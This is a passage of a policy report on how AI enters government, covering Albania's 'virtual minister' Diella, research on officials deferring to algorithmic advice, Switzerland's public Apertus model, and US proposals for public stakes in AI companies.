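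Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints the notice in which the court rejected three possible grounds for hearing the case. The court found that the decrees affected only Rama and set no general rule it could review. The MPs were not a party to any conflict of powers between state bodies. There was also no official whose eligibility the court could check, whatever the decrees called Diella. But the court added that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers.

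The court published its full reasoning on 9 November. It describes Diella as a program without legal capacity that helps process procurement data and is neither a minister nor a ministry. Two judges dissented and would have struck out the passages, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The court rejected the opposition's case but agreed that Albania has no AI minister.

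Another lawsuit raises the question of who is responsible for Diella. Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice the avatar uses, says she agreed to their use only on e-Albania. She is claiming €1 million from the cabinet, Rama, AKSHI and a private company that helped make the avatar, according to DW. She could not have sued Diella as a minister, because Diella does not legally hold that office. The government denies misusing Bisha's likeness.

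| Stage | Who had formal authority | Who had real authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on e-Albania, from January 2025 | The public bodies responsible for each document | AKSHI, which determined what the software could do |
| "Minister", from September 2025 | Rama, under the president's decree | Rama and AKSHI, with no sign that Diella decided anything |
| The suspect tenders | AKSHI's officials | A criminal group working with those officials, if the prosecutors are right |
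| After the ruling of October 2026 | Rama and his human ministers | The same people, with Diella as a tool at most |

Rama still supports the idea. At the United Nations in September 2026, he presented Diella as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

The ruling clearly settles who holds formal authority, but the court's description would still hold if Diella one day ranked the bids and an official approved its first choice every time. The official would still be exercising the power, and Diella would still be a tool.

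### Advisers in the cabinet room

Governments more often use AI as an adviser than as a decision-maker. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he quite often consulted chatbots for a second opinion. That summer, the United Arab Emirates announced that from January 2026 a national AI system would be an advisory member of its cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies. But in October 2025, Kazakhstan's state holding company, Samruk-Kazyna, said that an AI system had joined its board as a voting member.

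People usually defend this arrangement by saying that a person still decides, as at Norway's oil fund. Whether that is a real safeguard depends on how people treat the AI's advice, which researchers have tested.

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published the best-known experiments on the question, which they ran in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and other information that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The algorithm's advice was no more persuasive than the expert's in either the first study, with 605 people, or the second, with 904. In the second study, participants were also more likely to follow a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether they were told it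 came from an algorithm or an expert.

The 1,345 Dutch civil servants in the third study also did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert, and this time they showed no sign of the stereotype effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible but hard to confirm, since there was no comparable group of officials who had not heard of the scandal.

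These results show that officials don't trust a machine more than a human expert, which is reassuring, but officials could still trust both too much. The results also may not apply to language models, because the advice tested was only a score, while a language model gives its reasons in fluent prose and can answer objections.

Experiments with language models have found larger effects, though few have tested officials. Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) asked about 300 Americans to act as a city's mayor and divide money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Each participant discussed the budget with a chatbot, and the researchers had secretly given some of the chatbots a liberal or conservative slant. Participants who talked to a slanted chatbot moved their budgets toward its politics, even when their own were the opposite.

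Another 2025 trial tested whether trained people notice errors in AI advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI, to diagnose six cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted mistakes in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on their reasoning, against 85 per cent for the others. Expertise and training did not stop bad advice from lowering the doctors' scores, although they clearly did not accept everything they read.

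Judges seem less easily swayed by AI advice. In a Wisconsin experiment published in 2025, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues randomly determined whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation before setting bail. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and on the same cases the algorithm or a language model alone would have done worse than the judge. But in October 2025 two US federal judges told a senator that their staff had used AI in drafting error-ridden rulings, which were issued without the usual checks.

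Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, like many that officials do.

### How advice becomes decision

An adviser can gain real authority while the official keeps every legal power, as Aghion and Tirole's model of owners and agents predicts. This could happen with AI in four ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

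**The adviser decides which options the minister sees.** A minister who asks for ways to shorten hospital waiting lists might receive three, when a different adviser would have offered another three. The minister chooses freely, but only from that list. Fisher's experiment with people acting as mayors showed that a conversation can shift what people choose. Bernanke's review found that the Bank of England's committee depended on staff to tell it which questions the forecasting system could answer. No experiment has yet measured how an adviser's selection of options affects a cabinet.

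Officials who rely on AI advice may lose practice at judging cases themselves. The best evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. When the same doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced. This was not a randomised trial, and the patients may have differed. It is still a guess that officials who review benefit claims or tenders would lose their skills in the same way.

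People's effort can fall much faster than their skill. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters 44 job applications to assess with help from AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI relied on it more, so they put in less effort and were less accurate than those with the worse AI.

An official who follows AI advice and is wrong can blame the software, but one who overrules it and is wrong has to explain why. Suppose the first mistake causes the official 2 units of trouble and the second causes 10. If the official thinks the advice has probability p of being wrong, the expected trouble is 2p from following it and 10(1 − p) from overruling it. Overruling is safer only when p is above 10/12, or about 83 per cent, so an official trying to avoid trouble will follow advice that they are 70 per cent sure is wrong.

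The numbers are invented, but studies of working officials suggest the same thing. The economist Alex Albright compared bail decisions in Kentucky that came with an algorithm's recommendation with similar decisions that did not. Recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by about 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant went on to commit a crime. In Poland, job centre staff could change the category that software had assigned to an unemployed person, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. That figure alone doesn't show whether the software was good or staff were afraid to overrule it, though critics of the scheme doubted that the software was good enough to explain so few changes.

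**The same model can already advise both an agency and its overseer.** The Emirati system would advise both the cabinet and the boards of government-owned companies. Anthropic's $1 offer to US agencies in 2025 also covered Congress and the courts. In October 2025, Rama said Diella would have 83 "children", assistants for each of his party's MPs that would follow debates and suggest replies. Parliament is supposed to check the government, but these MPs would be doing so with the government's own software, and opposition MPs would not get the assistants.

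Suppose an agency's model and its overseer's model are each wrong in 500 cases out of 10,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 25 cases. If the overseer's model repeats 60 per cent of the agency's mistakes, both will be wrong in 300. Switching suppliers may help less than it seems to. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled themselves. There is good evidence that models share mistakes, but it is not known whether this has yet caused a parliament or an auditor to miss something.

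### AI on the overseers' side

There is also evidence that officials catch a machine's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score for each family. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong for a time, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had the caller's account and the county's records, which gave them some basis for doubting the score. Robodebt's officers lost that kind of independent information when they stopped phoning employers.

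Overseers usually have the legal right to see far more than they have time to read. The US Congress cannot examine every contract, and Albania's auditors cannot study every tender, but AI could help by reading the rest.

Brazil has the best-tested example. Its federal audit agency chose towns at random and examined how they spent public money. Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni trained a program on the results to predict corruption from a town's budget. They calculated that the agency would have found almost twice as many corrupt towns with the same number of audits if it had followed the program's predictions instead of a lottery. The real gain would probably be smaller, because this was a simulation on past data and dishonest mayors would learn to disguise their budgets if they knew what the program checked. Keeping some audits random would limit the benefit of disguising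 a budget.

Brazil's auditors also use a program called Alice, which reads new tender notices every day and alerts them to suspicious ones. It does roughly what Rama wanted from Diella, but it helps auditors check tenders and leaves the award to others. An auditor can ask why a requirement is so narrow before the state signs the contract. The federal audit court also has a chatbot built on OpenAI's models, so even the court shares a supplier with many of the bodies it audits.

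The Italian Chamber of Deputies presented three AI tools in July 2025, including one to help its research staff and another to help members draft amendments. The US House of Representatives began giving its staff Microsoft's Copilot that autumn. These tools could let members with small offices study a bill without relying on summaries from ministers or lobbyists. Neither chamber has published a test of whether members now find more errors in what governments tell them.

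Such a test would be fairly easy to run. A committee could take old cases in which an agency's account later proved false, give half of its researchers an AI assistant, and count how many false claims each group found. The result would depend heavily on what the assistant could read. If it had seen only the Post Office's letters to ministers, it would have summarised the company's mistaken account. With access to Fujitsu's error logs, it might have found the faults that sub-postmasters had been reporting for years.

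## Publicly built AI models: Switzerland's Apertus

A parliament that does not want to share an AI supplier with the bodies it oversees could use a publicly built model. Switzerland's two federal universities of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released one called Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. A year later, the Swiss parliament approved a trial of an AI assistant for its members. Fichter (2026), in *Welche Sprachmodelle stecken hinter der neuen "KI" für das Bundesparlament?*, reports that members can choose among models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Google and the French company Mistral, but not Apertus.

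### What the Swiss built

Apertus is a language model in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips at once (*Apertus*, 2025). The larger model took about 6 million hours of chip time. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $12 million, compared with an estimated $190 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The ETH Board, which supervises ETH Zurich and EPFL, has given the wider Swiss AI Initiative CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028 (ETH Board, *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*).

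The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of it is not in English. The team used only openly available data and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even where older copies existed. Most "open" models come without their training data. The Apertus team published the scripts for preparing its data, along with the finished model, intermediate versions and the code, under a licence that allows commercial use.

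The team released 16 small models in June 2026 and Apertus 1.5 in July. Version 1.5 reasons better and can also interpret images and audio. Version 2.0 should follow in 2027.

Apertus is well behind the leading commercial models. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) quotes an engineer at Artificialy, a company that uses Apertus, who thought the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tried several models on 20 questions for a city information service and reported the results in *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*. Apertus 1.5 gave good answers to 15 questions, up from 13 for the first version. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, gave good answers to 18, and the newer GPT-5.6 Luna to 19. Twenty questions are too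 few to measure the gap precisely, but in the Apertus team's own tests, the first version also scored well below other open models of its size in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

Apertus does better at translation, especially between Switzerland's national languages. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents, including its migration office's personal files, without sending them to a commercial provider. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Basel news outlet that uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their position. By September 2026 Apertus had passed four million downloads, though its community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments. Anchisi's *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (2026) reports that the Swiss company Proton added Apertus to its AI assistant that month,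 giving the researchers their first direct feedback from real-world use.

### Who decides what it learns

The researchers chose the data and wrote the values. For questions whose answers depend on moral or political views, they drew up a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, based on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus. One article requires that "ultimate control and decision-making authority always remain with humans".

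The team used other companies' models to apply the charter. Alibaba's Qwen classified about 73,000 of the 453,000 training questions as controversial. Qwen, Meta's Llama and an early version of Apertus wrote answers to them. Qwen then scored each answer from 1 to 9 against the charter, and the team trained Apertus toward the higher-scoring answers. The Swiss charter therefore shaped Apertus through a Chinese company's model. This may not have distorted anything, and outsiders can check because the team published its instructions to Qwen.

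After writing the charter, the researchers showed each article to 163 Swiss residents and asked how far chatbots should follow it. On average, 97.3 per cent agreed, not counting undecided answers. This support is weaker than it looks, because hardly anybody objects to accurate answers or to preventing harm. Respondents could not add or delete articles. They ranked the articles by importance, but Qwen's instructions did not include the rankings, only the charter and a request for a mark. The team says it plans to open the charter to wider participation.

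Nobody fully controls what Apertus refuses to do. Under its charter, Apertus should refuse harmful requests, but anyone can download the open model and retrain it to comply. The team therefore filtered toxic text and personal information out of the training data and left further safeguards to whoever runs the model. On HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, the larger model complied with about 10 per cent of direct requests and 32 per cent of all requests, including attempts to trick it.

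The chain of delegation from a Swiss voter to the researchers has six links. Voters elect parliament, parliament elects the government, and the government appoints the ETH Board, which supervises the heads of the two universities. The university heads set up the Swiss National AI Institute, which runs the initiative and oversees the project's leaders. The ETH Board could cut off funding, but the constitution protects freedom of research, so a minister could not simply order a change to the charter. This protects Apertus from a takeover like that of Polish television, but it also leaves the public without a quick way to correct the researchers.

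Swiss citizens still have more options than most people. They can force a national vote on changing the constitution by collecting 100,000 signatures in 18 months. Parliament can also overrule the government. Netzwoche's *Nationalrat will eine souveräne Schweizer KI-Infrastruktur* (2026) reports that both chambers passed a motion for publicly supported digital infrastructure, including AI, although the government opposed it. These powers are strong, but far too broad for changing how a model discusses immigration or euthanasia.

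For smaller changes, individuals can act directly. A website owner can block AI crawlers, anyone can report a bad answer, and a programmer can download Apertus and retrain it. Retraining changes only the programmer's copy, not the version that Ticino or Proton uses. The Swiss Science Council's *Synergise. Strategise. Realise* (May 2026) reported a perception that the initiative benefits the federal universities and institutes more than the nation.

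### When the public helps write the rules

Members of the public can help write an AI system's rules as well as approve a finished text. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues described the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online tool where people propose statements and vote on each other's. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with broad support across groups of differing opinion, and reworded them as instructions for training a model.

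The resulting rules overlapped by roughly half with those Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more weight on balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one model on each set of rules and compared the two models.

Public input changed the model's behaviour without making it less capable. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. In a test of stereotypes, the model with the public's rules showed less bias in all nine social categories, including age, disability and race. On contentious subjects, it tended to recast the question in positive terms where the other model refused to answer. Their political leanings were similar.

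The experiment gave the participants influence but no authority. Anthropic decided which statements to merge, how to word them and whether to use the result. In 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. Still, this private company's experiment gave the public a larger part in drafting a model's rules than the makers of Apertus gave Swiss residents two years later.

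### Other designs

Public money can also pay for computers or for a service that runs other people's models. California's AI safety law of September 2025 set up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that researchers and smaller organisations could use. OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025, is building open models for European languages. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit project, lets people use Apertus and similar models through a website. It has offered the new version of Apertus since its release, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

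| Design | Who appoints those in charge | Funding | Public input | Who can audit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | The two universities, under a board that the government appoints | Federal money and computing time, plus partners and donations | A survey of 163 residents, and error reports | The federal audit office for money; anyone for the model |
| CalCompute | A state minister chooses eight of the 14 planners, and leaders in the legislature choose six | Depends on the state budget; may take donations | Seats for unions, ethicists and consumer advocates | The legislature, which receives the plan, and the state auditor |
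| OpenEuroLLM | Its 20 partners, which include universities, companies and computing centres | €37.4 million, of which the EU pays €20.6 million | Mainly through open-source groups | The European Commission and the EU's Court of Auditors, for money |
| Public AI Inference Utility | The non-profit itself | Largely donated computing power | Informal, through users and volunteers | No public auditor, but its software is open |

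CalCompute has the strongest claim to giving people an equal say, because the law reserves seats for people outside government and research. But those seats are in a group that writes a plan, and the law doesn't specify who would run the cluster. The auditors of Apertus and OpenEuroLLM can check whether the money was spent properly, but that is little help in judging whether a model's values suit the people who paid for it.

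A community can also keep control by staying small. *AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025) describes Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, which asked its community for recordings of the endangered Māori language and collected 310 hours from 2,500 people in ten days. It trained its own model on its own hardware and wrote a licence to stop others from using the data against the community. Contributors could see what the data was for and could have refused. Getting such consent would be much harder for 15 trillion fragments of text from the web.

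### The public option

The best-known case for public models comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who argued in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (2023) that the US government should develop models itself and let anyone build on them. They rejected the cheaper alternative of licensing models from private companies because the public would learn little about how those companies trained them.

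A June 2026 essay on Schneier on Security explains how a publicly built AI model could influence companies that the public does not own. The model would set a baseline for price, openness and treatment of users that private firms would have to match to win customers. The essay presents Apertus as the pioneer. It also distinguishes public AI from "sovereign AI", the idea that every country needs its own AI infrastructure. It argues that technology companies often use that slogan to sell to governments, which then spend public money without gaining public control.

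The distinction is useful, but projects do not divide neatly along it. OpenEuroLLM has public money and open models, but one of its two leaders comes from Silo AI, a Finnish company that the American chipmaker AMD bought in 2024. The Swiss AI Initiative's website *Open weights, open data, open science* describes Apertus as a model for "sovereign AI". By the five tests, Apertus belongs somewhere in between, because it is publicly funded and open but researchers mostly set its direction.

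### How much pressure a weaker model can apply

A free public model limits private firms only to the extent that customers would use it instead. Suppose a commercial assistant is worth $50 a month to a customer and the public one is worth $20. The company can charge up to $30, or charge less and impose conditions the customer dislikes, before the customer switches. If the public model were worth $45, the company could charge at most $5. Apertus may already limit firms this way in translating confidential documents, but it does so very little in programming, where companies expect to earn much of their money.

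The Swiss parliament's AI assistant runs on computers in Switzerland belonging to Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the state, so members' papers stay in the country. Parliament got this protection with free foreign models rather than Apertus, even though Swisscom is a partner of the Swiss AI Initiative. Apertus could also have offered the chance to inspect the training data, but the people who chose the models evidently did not think that outweighed other considerations.

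Apertus does very well on the information test because it is open. Outsiders can examine the data or repeat the training instead of relying on the makers' account, although Bovens would object that nobody is obliged to do so. Openness also weakens override, because if parliament decided that Apertus was dangerous, it could stop the next version but could not recall copies already downloaded.

A public body that uses Apertus can keep its copy for ever and move it to another computer, so no supplier can raise the price or withdraw it. The makers are less free, because they need Nvidia's chips and built on Nvidia's training software. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe a memory fault that they had to work around because only a new driver, the software that controls the chip, could fully fix it. In January 2025 the US government announced limits on exports of advanced chips that would have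 covered Switzerland, but it withdrew them in May, before they took effect. The Alps supercomputer would have kept working under those limits, but a larger successor might have been harder to build.

Supporters of public models have responded to the criticism that these models are weaker than private ones. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Its purpose is to give organisations a model they can examine and adapt. Kostakis and Tympas argue that small specialised models can match large general ones at particular tasks, as Ticino's translations suggest. Schneier and Sanders accepted in 2023 that a public model might be worse and improve more slowly, but thought wider access would justify this.

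A public model can also set a standard of conduct. The Apertus team measured part of the loss in quality that comes from respecting website owners' wishes, which companies often say would prevent them from building a good model. When the team removed material with restrictive licences from one set of fine-tuning data, average scores on multilingual tests fell by 4.3 per cent. If the rest of the loss is similarly small, most of the gap between Apertus and the leading models comes from less computing power and less training, and lawmakers could require private firms to respect owners' wishes without doing the firms serious harm. One measurement on fine-tuning data is not enough to establish this, but outsiders would not have even that without a public model.

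Public ownership of Apertus gives the Swiss no say over the models that most of them probably use. Apertus's owners cannot delay a release by OpenAI or see OpenAI's safety tests. To influence the most capable systems through a public option, a government would have to build one and keep it up to date.

### Taking over failing companies

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) suggest a way for the government to acquire strong models without building them. OpenAI and Anthropic both applied in June to sell shares to the public. If investors decide that the companies cannot make a lasting profit, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over and divide each in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. The computing side would work like a water or electricity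 utility, with local or regional owners and regulated charges.

They think the companies might fail because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while rivals give away models that are nearly as good. These are also reasons for a government to hesitate, since it would inherit the same costs. They answer that public laboratories could cooperate where companies duplicate each other's work, and train new models only when the benefit justified the expense. That would save money, but if Chinese developers or Google kept training new models at the current pace, the public model would gradually fall behind the leading ones, as Apertus has.

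The plan also depends on keeping the companies' researchers. Schneier and Sanders say the companies' value lies partly in these talented people, but would put them on civil service pay and let anyone who objected leave. In a market crash, many might have nowhere better to go, but if only these two companies failed, competitors would hire the best of them, leaving the state with ageing models.

The national laboratories they cite add a layer of delegation. The US Department of Energy owns 17, including Los Alamos, and contractors such as universities and companies run 16 of them. A nationalised OpenAI run the same way would answer to Congress through a department and a contractor, and the contractor might well employ the managers who ran the company before.

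## The US bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies while they are succeeding, whereas Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the government to take over AI companies if they fail. The senator introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, listed in the Senate record as S. 4825, on 18 June 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. In late August, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) described the bill with its original terms. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, and the senator would then have to introduce it again.

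### A tax paid in new shares

The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and computers used for AI, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. It would reach chipmakers and robot manufacturers as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI work, so Google would have to turn Gemini into a separate company.

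Each company would pay the tax by creating new shares until the Treasury held half. In an example from the right-leaning American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100. The old owners would keep their shares, but their stake in the company would halve. The company would also have to give the Treasury a matching share for each one it issued later, including those it gave to employees. Nothing in the bill would reduce the Treasury's holding if the company bought shares back. If the company in the example bought ten from private owners, the Treasury would have 100 of the remaining 190, or nearly 53 per cent.

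The shares would go into a public fund. Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing. Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this would start at more than $1,000 a person.

That payment would cost about $350 billion a year, and the bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, but acknowledged that many AI firms do not yet make a profit. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, even Wilkins and Tucker (2026), who support public stakes, expect dividends of only tens of billions of dollars at current valuations. Dividends of $35 billion would pay each American about $100.

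Companies would probably challenge the tax in court. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, cites a colleague's argument that the tax would break the constitutional rule against taking private property without fair payment. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who proposed the idea, reply that governments can collect taxes in things other than cash. They cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The decision supports the form of payment, but it does little to settle whether a tax can take half a company.

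### Seven commissioners

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would nominate its seven members and the Senate would confirm them. The Senate majority leader would supply candidate lists for four seats, including the chair's, and the Speaker of the House for the other three. One member would represent labour and another public safety or national security. Three more would need experience in managing public funds, AI or privacy.

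No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to the same party. But when one party holds the presidency, the Senate and the House, as sometimes happens, it could choose all seven, including those who aren't members of the party. For five of the seats, the leaders would have to consult senior committee members from both parties, but could ignore their advice.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission to the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve 14-year terms that end in different years. The commissioners would serve five-year terms, which the bill does not stagger. If they all took office together, a later president could replace the whole commission at once.

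A president might not need to wait that long. The bill allows dismissal only on the same narrow grounds that once protected members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Supreme Court ruled against that protection 11 days after Sanders introduced his bill. Lawyers for the bill's commission could argue that voting shares differs from the FTC's work of making rules and judging cases. If they lost, the president could dismiss a commissioner over a single vote.

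### What half the votes can do

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promises that the government would get voting shares and equal representation on each company's board, so that it can "block decisions that hurt our citizens". Half the votes would be enough to block a merger or a change to the company's rules. But if the private shareholders voted together, the commission could not pass anything against them.

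At a listed company, the private shareholders would rarely all vote. If owners of 80 of the 100 private shares took part, the commission would cast 100 of 180 votes, or 56 per cent. It could then win any ordinary vote and elect every director. At an unlisted company, a few founders and investors hold most of the stock and would all vote, so contested elections would end in ties. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, a tie usually leaves the existing directors in place. The bill tells the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, but does not guarantee the equal representation that Sanders promised.

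If the commission did get half the board seats, its directors could block a $20 billion data centre, because a tied vote would defeat the proposal. But they could not by themselves stop executives who already had permission to release models, because that would take a majority. This is a serious gap, since Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. Congress could close it by requiring board approval for every major release, so that a tied vote would block the release.

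The bill goes further on what the public's directors may do. Directors normally have to serve the company and its shareholders, who can sue them if they don't. The commission's directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency ahead of shareholders' interests. Nobody could sue them, or a board that voted with them, for doing so.

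The bill does not rank the five goals, though. One director could support a plan to automate 10,000 jobs because it would save energy, another could oppose it because of the lost jobs, and both would be doing their duty. This gives directors a lot of discretion and makes it hard for voters to show that any of them has failed.

### What the commissioners would know

The commission would have no power to inspect a company or test its models. It would learn about the companies mainly through its directors, who could demand documents from managers. But the managers would know far more than the directors about which documents mattered, as the Post Office's executives did about Horizon.

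The bill would make it hard for the commission to hire experts, even though the fund would pay its costs and 0.01% of $7 trillion is $700 million a year. Staff salaries are capped at a civil service rate below $200,000, a small fraction of what leading AI researchers earn. The bill also bars anyone who has worked for a covered company in the past two years from becoming a commissioner. This rule is a sensible guard against conflicts of interest, but it excludes most people who have recently built a frontier model.

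The commission could borrow federal employees, including those at the Commerce Department who have tested frontier models. It could also ask a company's rivals about its claims, as Lupia and McCubbins would advise. And it could use AI to read company documents, though the best systems for this would probably come from companies it half owned. An amendment giving the commission's own testers access to each model before release would help more than any of these measures.

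The public would know even less. The commission would have to publish its shareholder votes every quarter, but most of these would be routine, like those of Norway's fund. The important arguments would take place in board meetings, and the bill's rule for reporting on those seems to contain a drafting mistake. It requires a yearly report on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, but another clause bars commissioners from those boards, so the report would be empty if the bill were read literally.

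Even a corrected version would leave out "material nonpublic information", meaning confidential facts that could affect the share price, such as whether a company's next model is dangerous or late. The bill does not require the commission to publish this information once it is no longer sensitive. Publishing it after a year or two would protect the companies and still let voters judge the directors.

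### One owner of several racing companies

Because the fund would own half of each rival company, it could lose less than private shareholders when one of them slows down. Suppose one company delays a risky model and loses $100 billion in value, while its rival gains $80 billion. The first company's private shareholders lose $50 billion. The fund also loses $50 billion on that company, but it gains $40 billion on the rival, so its net loss is $10 billion.

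The same position would tempt the fund to let both companies raise their prices. The bill tries to prevent this by barring the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct. The commission could probably vote for one company to delay a release. Voting for all of them to delay until they had passed the same safety test would be much more likely to break this rule, because release timing is a competitive decision and the clause makes no exception for safety.

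The American Action Forum worries instead that the clause would be too weak. It doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when the public's directors at every company have the same goals. Both worries may be right, because it would be hard to catch directors who quietly took the same line on prices but easy to challenge a safety pause that the commission announced openly.

Congress could allow joint safety measures as long as the commission published them in advance. It could also order a pause by law, which would bind every company in the country without the government owning any of them. Neither would bind foreign developers.

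### Smaller stakes and purpose trusts

OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund would rely on donated shares. Industry sources in Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) estimated that the stake would likely be 1 to 5 per cent. The Next Web (2026) values 5 per cent of OpenAI at $42.6 billion. If a fund with that stake paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, each American would get a little over $6. Other companies would have to join to make the payment worth having, but Tom's Hardware reported in July that none had indicated it would.

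President Trump told reporters that a public stake "would be a beautiful thing," according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), but the Congressional Research Service noted that the White House had released no details by July. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect any deal between Trump and Altman to bring non-voting shares or only a right to some of the revenue. They point out that a later administration could cancel a private contract without consulting the public. An act of Congress is harder to undo, and Axios reported that a stake in the AI companies would probably require one.

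Purpose trusts would keep ownership away from both investors and the government. An ordinary trust manages property for particular people, while a purpose trust must use it for a stated aim. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) proposes them because the state of American democracy gives reason to doubt that a large government stake would produce good results. Several trusts could also pursue different aims at the same time.

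Anthropic already has a similar arrangement. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who hold a special class of shares. At first these shares let them elect one of the company's five directors, and later three, a majority. The trustees choose their own successors, so the public has no part in choosing them. Sanders's bill would weaken this arrangement, probably by accident. The Treasury would receive half of every class of shares, including the trustees', so they could no longer elect a director without the commission's agreement.

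| Proposal or example | Size of the stake | Votes attached | Who would cast them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of every class of shares | Half | Seven commissioners |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5 per cent | Unpublished; Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect none | Unknown |
| Trump's "partnership" | 1 to 5 per cent in early talks | Unpublished | Unknown |
| US government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel | A single special share | A veto over certain decisions, such as closing plants | The administration |
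| Anthropic's trust | A special class of shares | Power to elect most of the board | Trustees who choose their successors |

The two smallest holdings in the table, the golden share and the trust's, give more power over particular decisions than a 5 per cent stake would. If the aim is control, Congress could take a veto over dangerous releases without taking the other shares. The public would then get no income from the companies, and the government would have much less reason to care about their share prices.

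### The regulator as shareholder

Schneier and Nathan Sanders think public ownership would make it easier for companies to influence the government. They argue in Schneier on Security that a fund that owned part of Nvidia would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They suspect that AI billionaires welcome public stakes because they expect to gain more from favourable policy than they give up in shares. They would rather tax data centres' energy use and build a public option.

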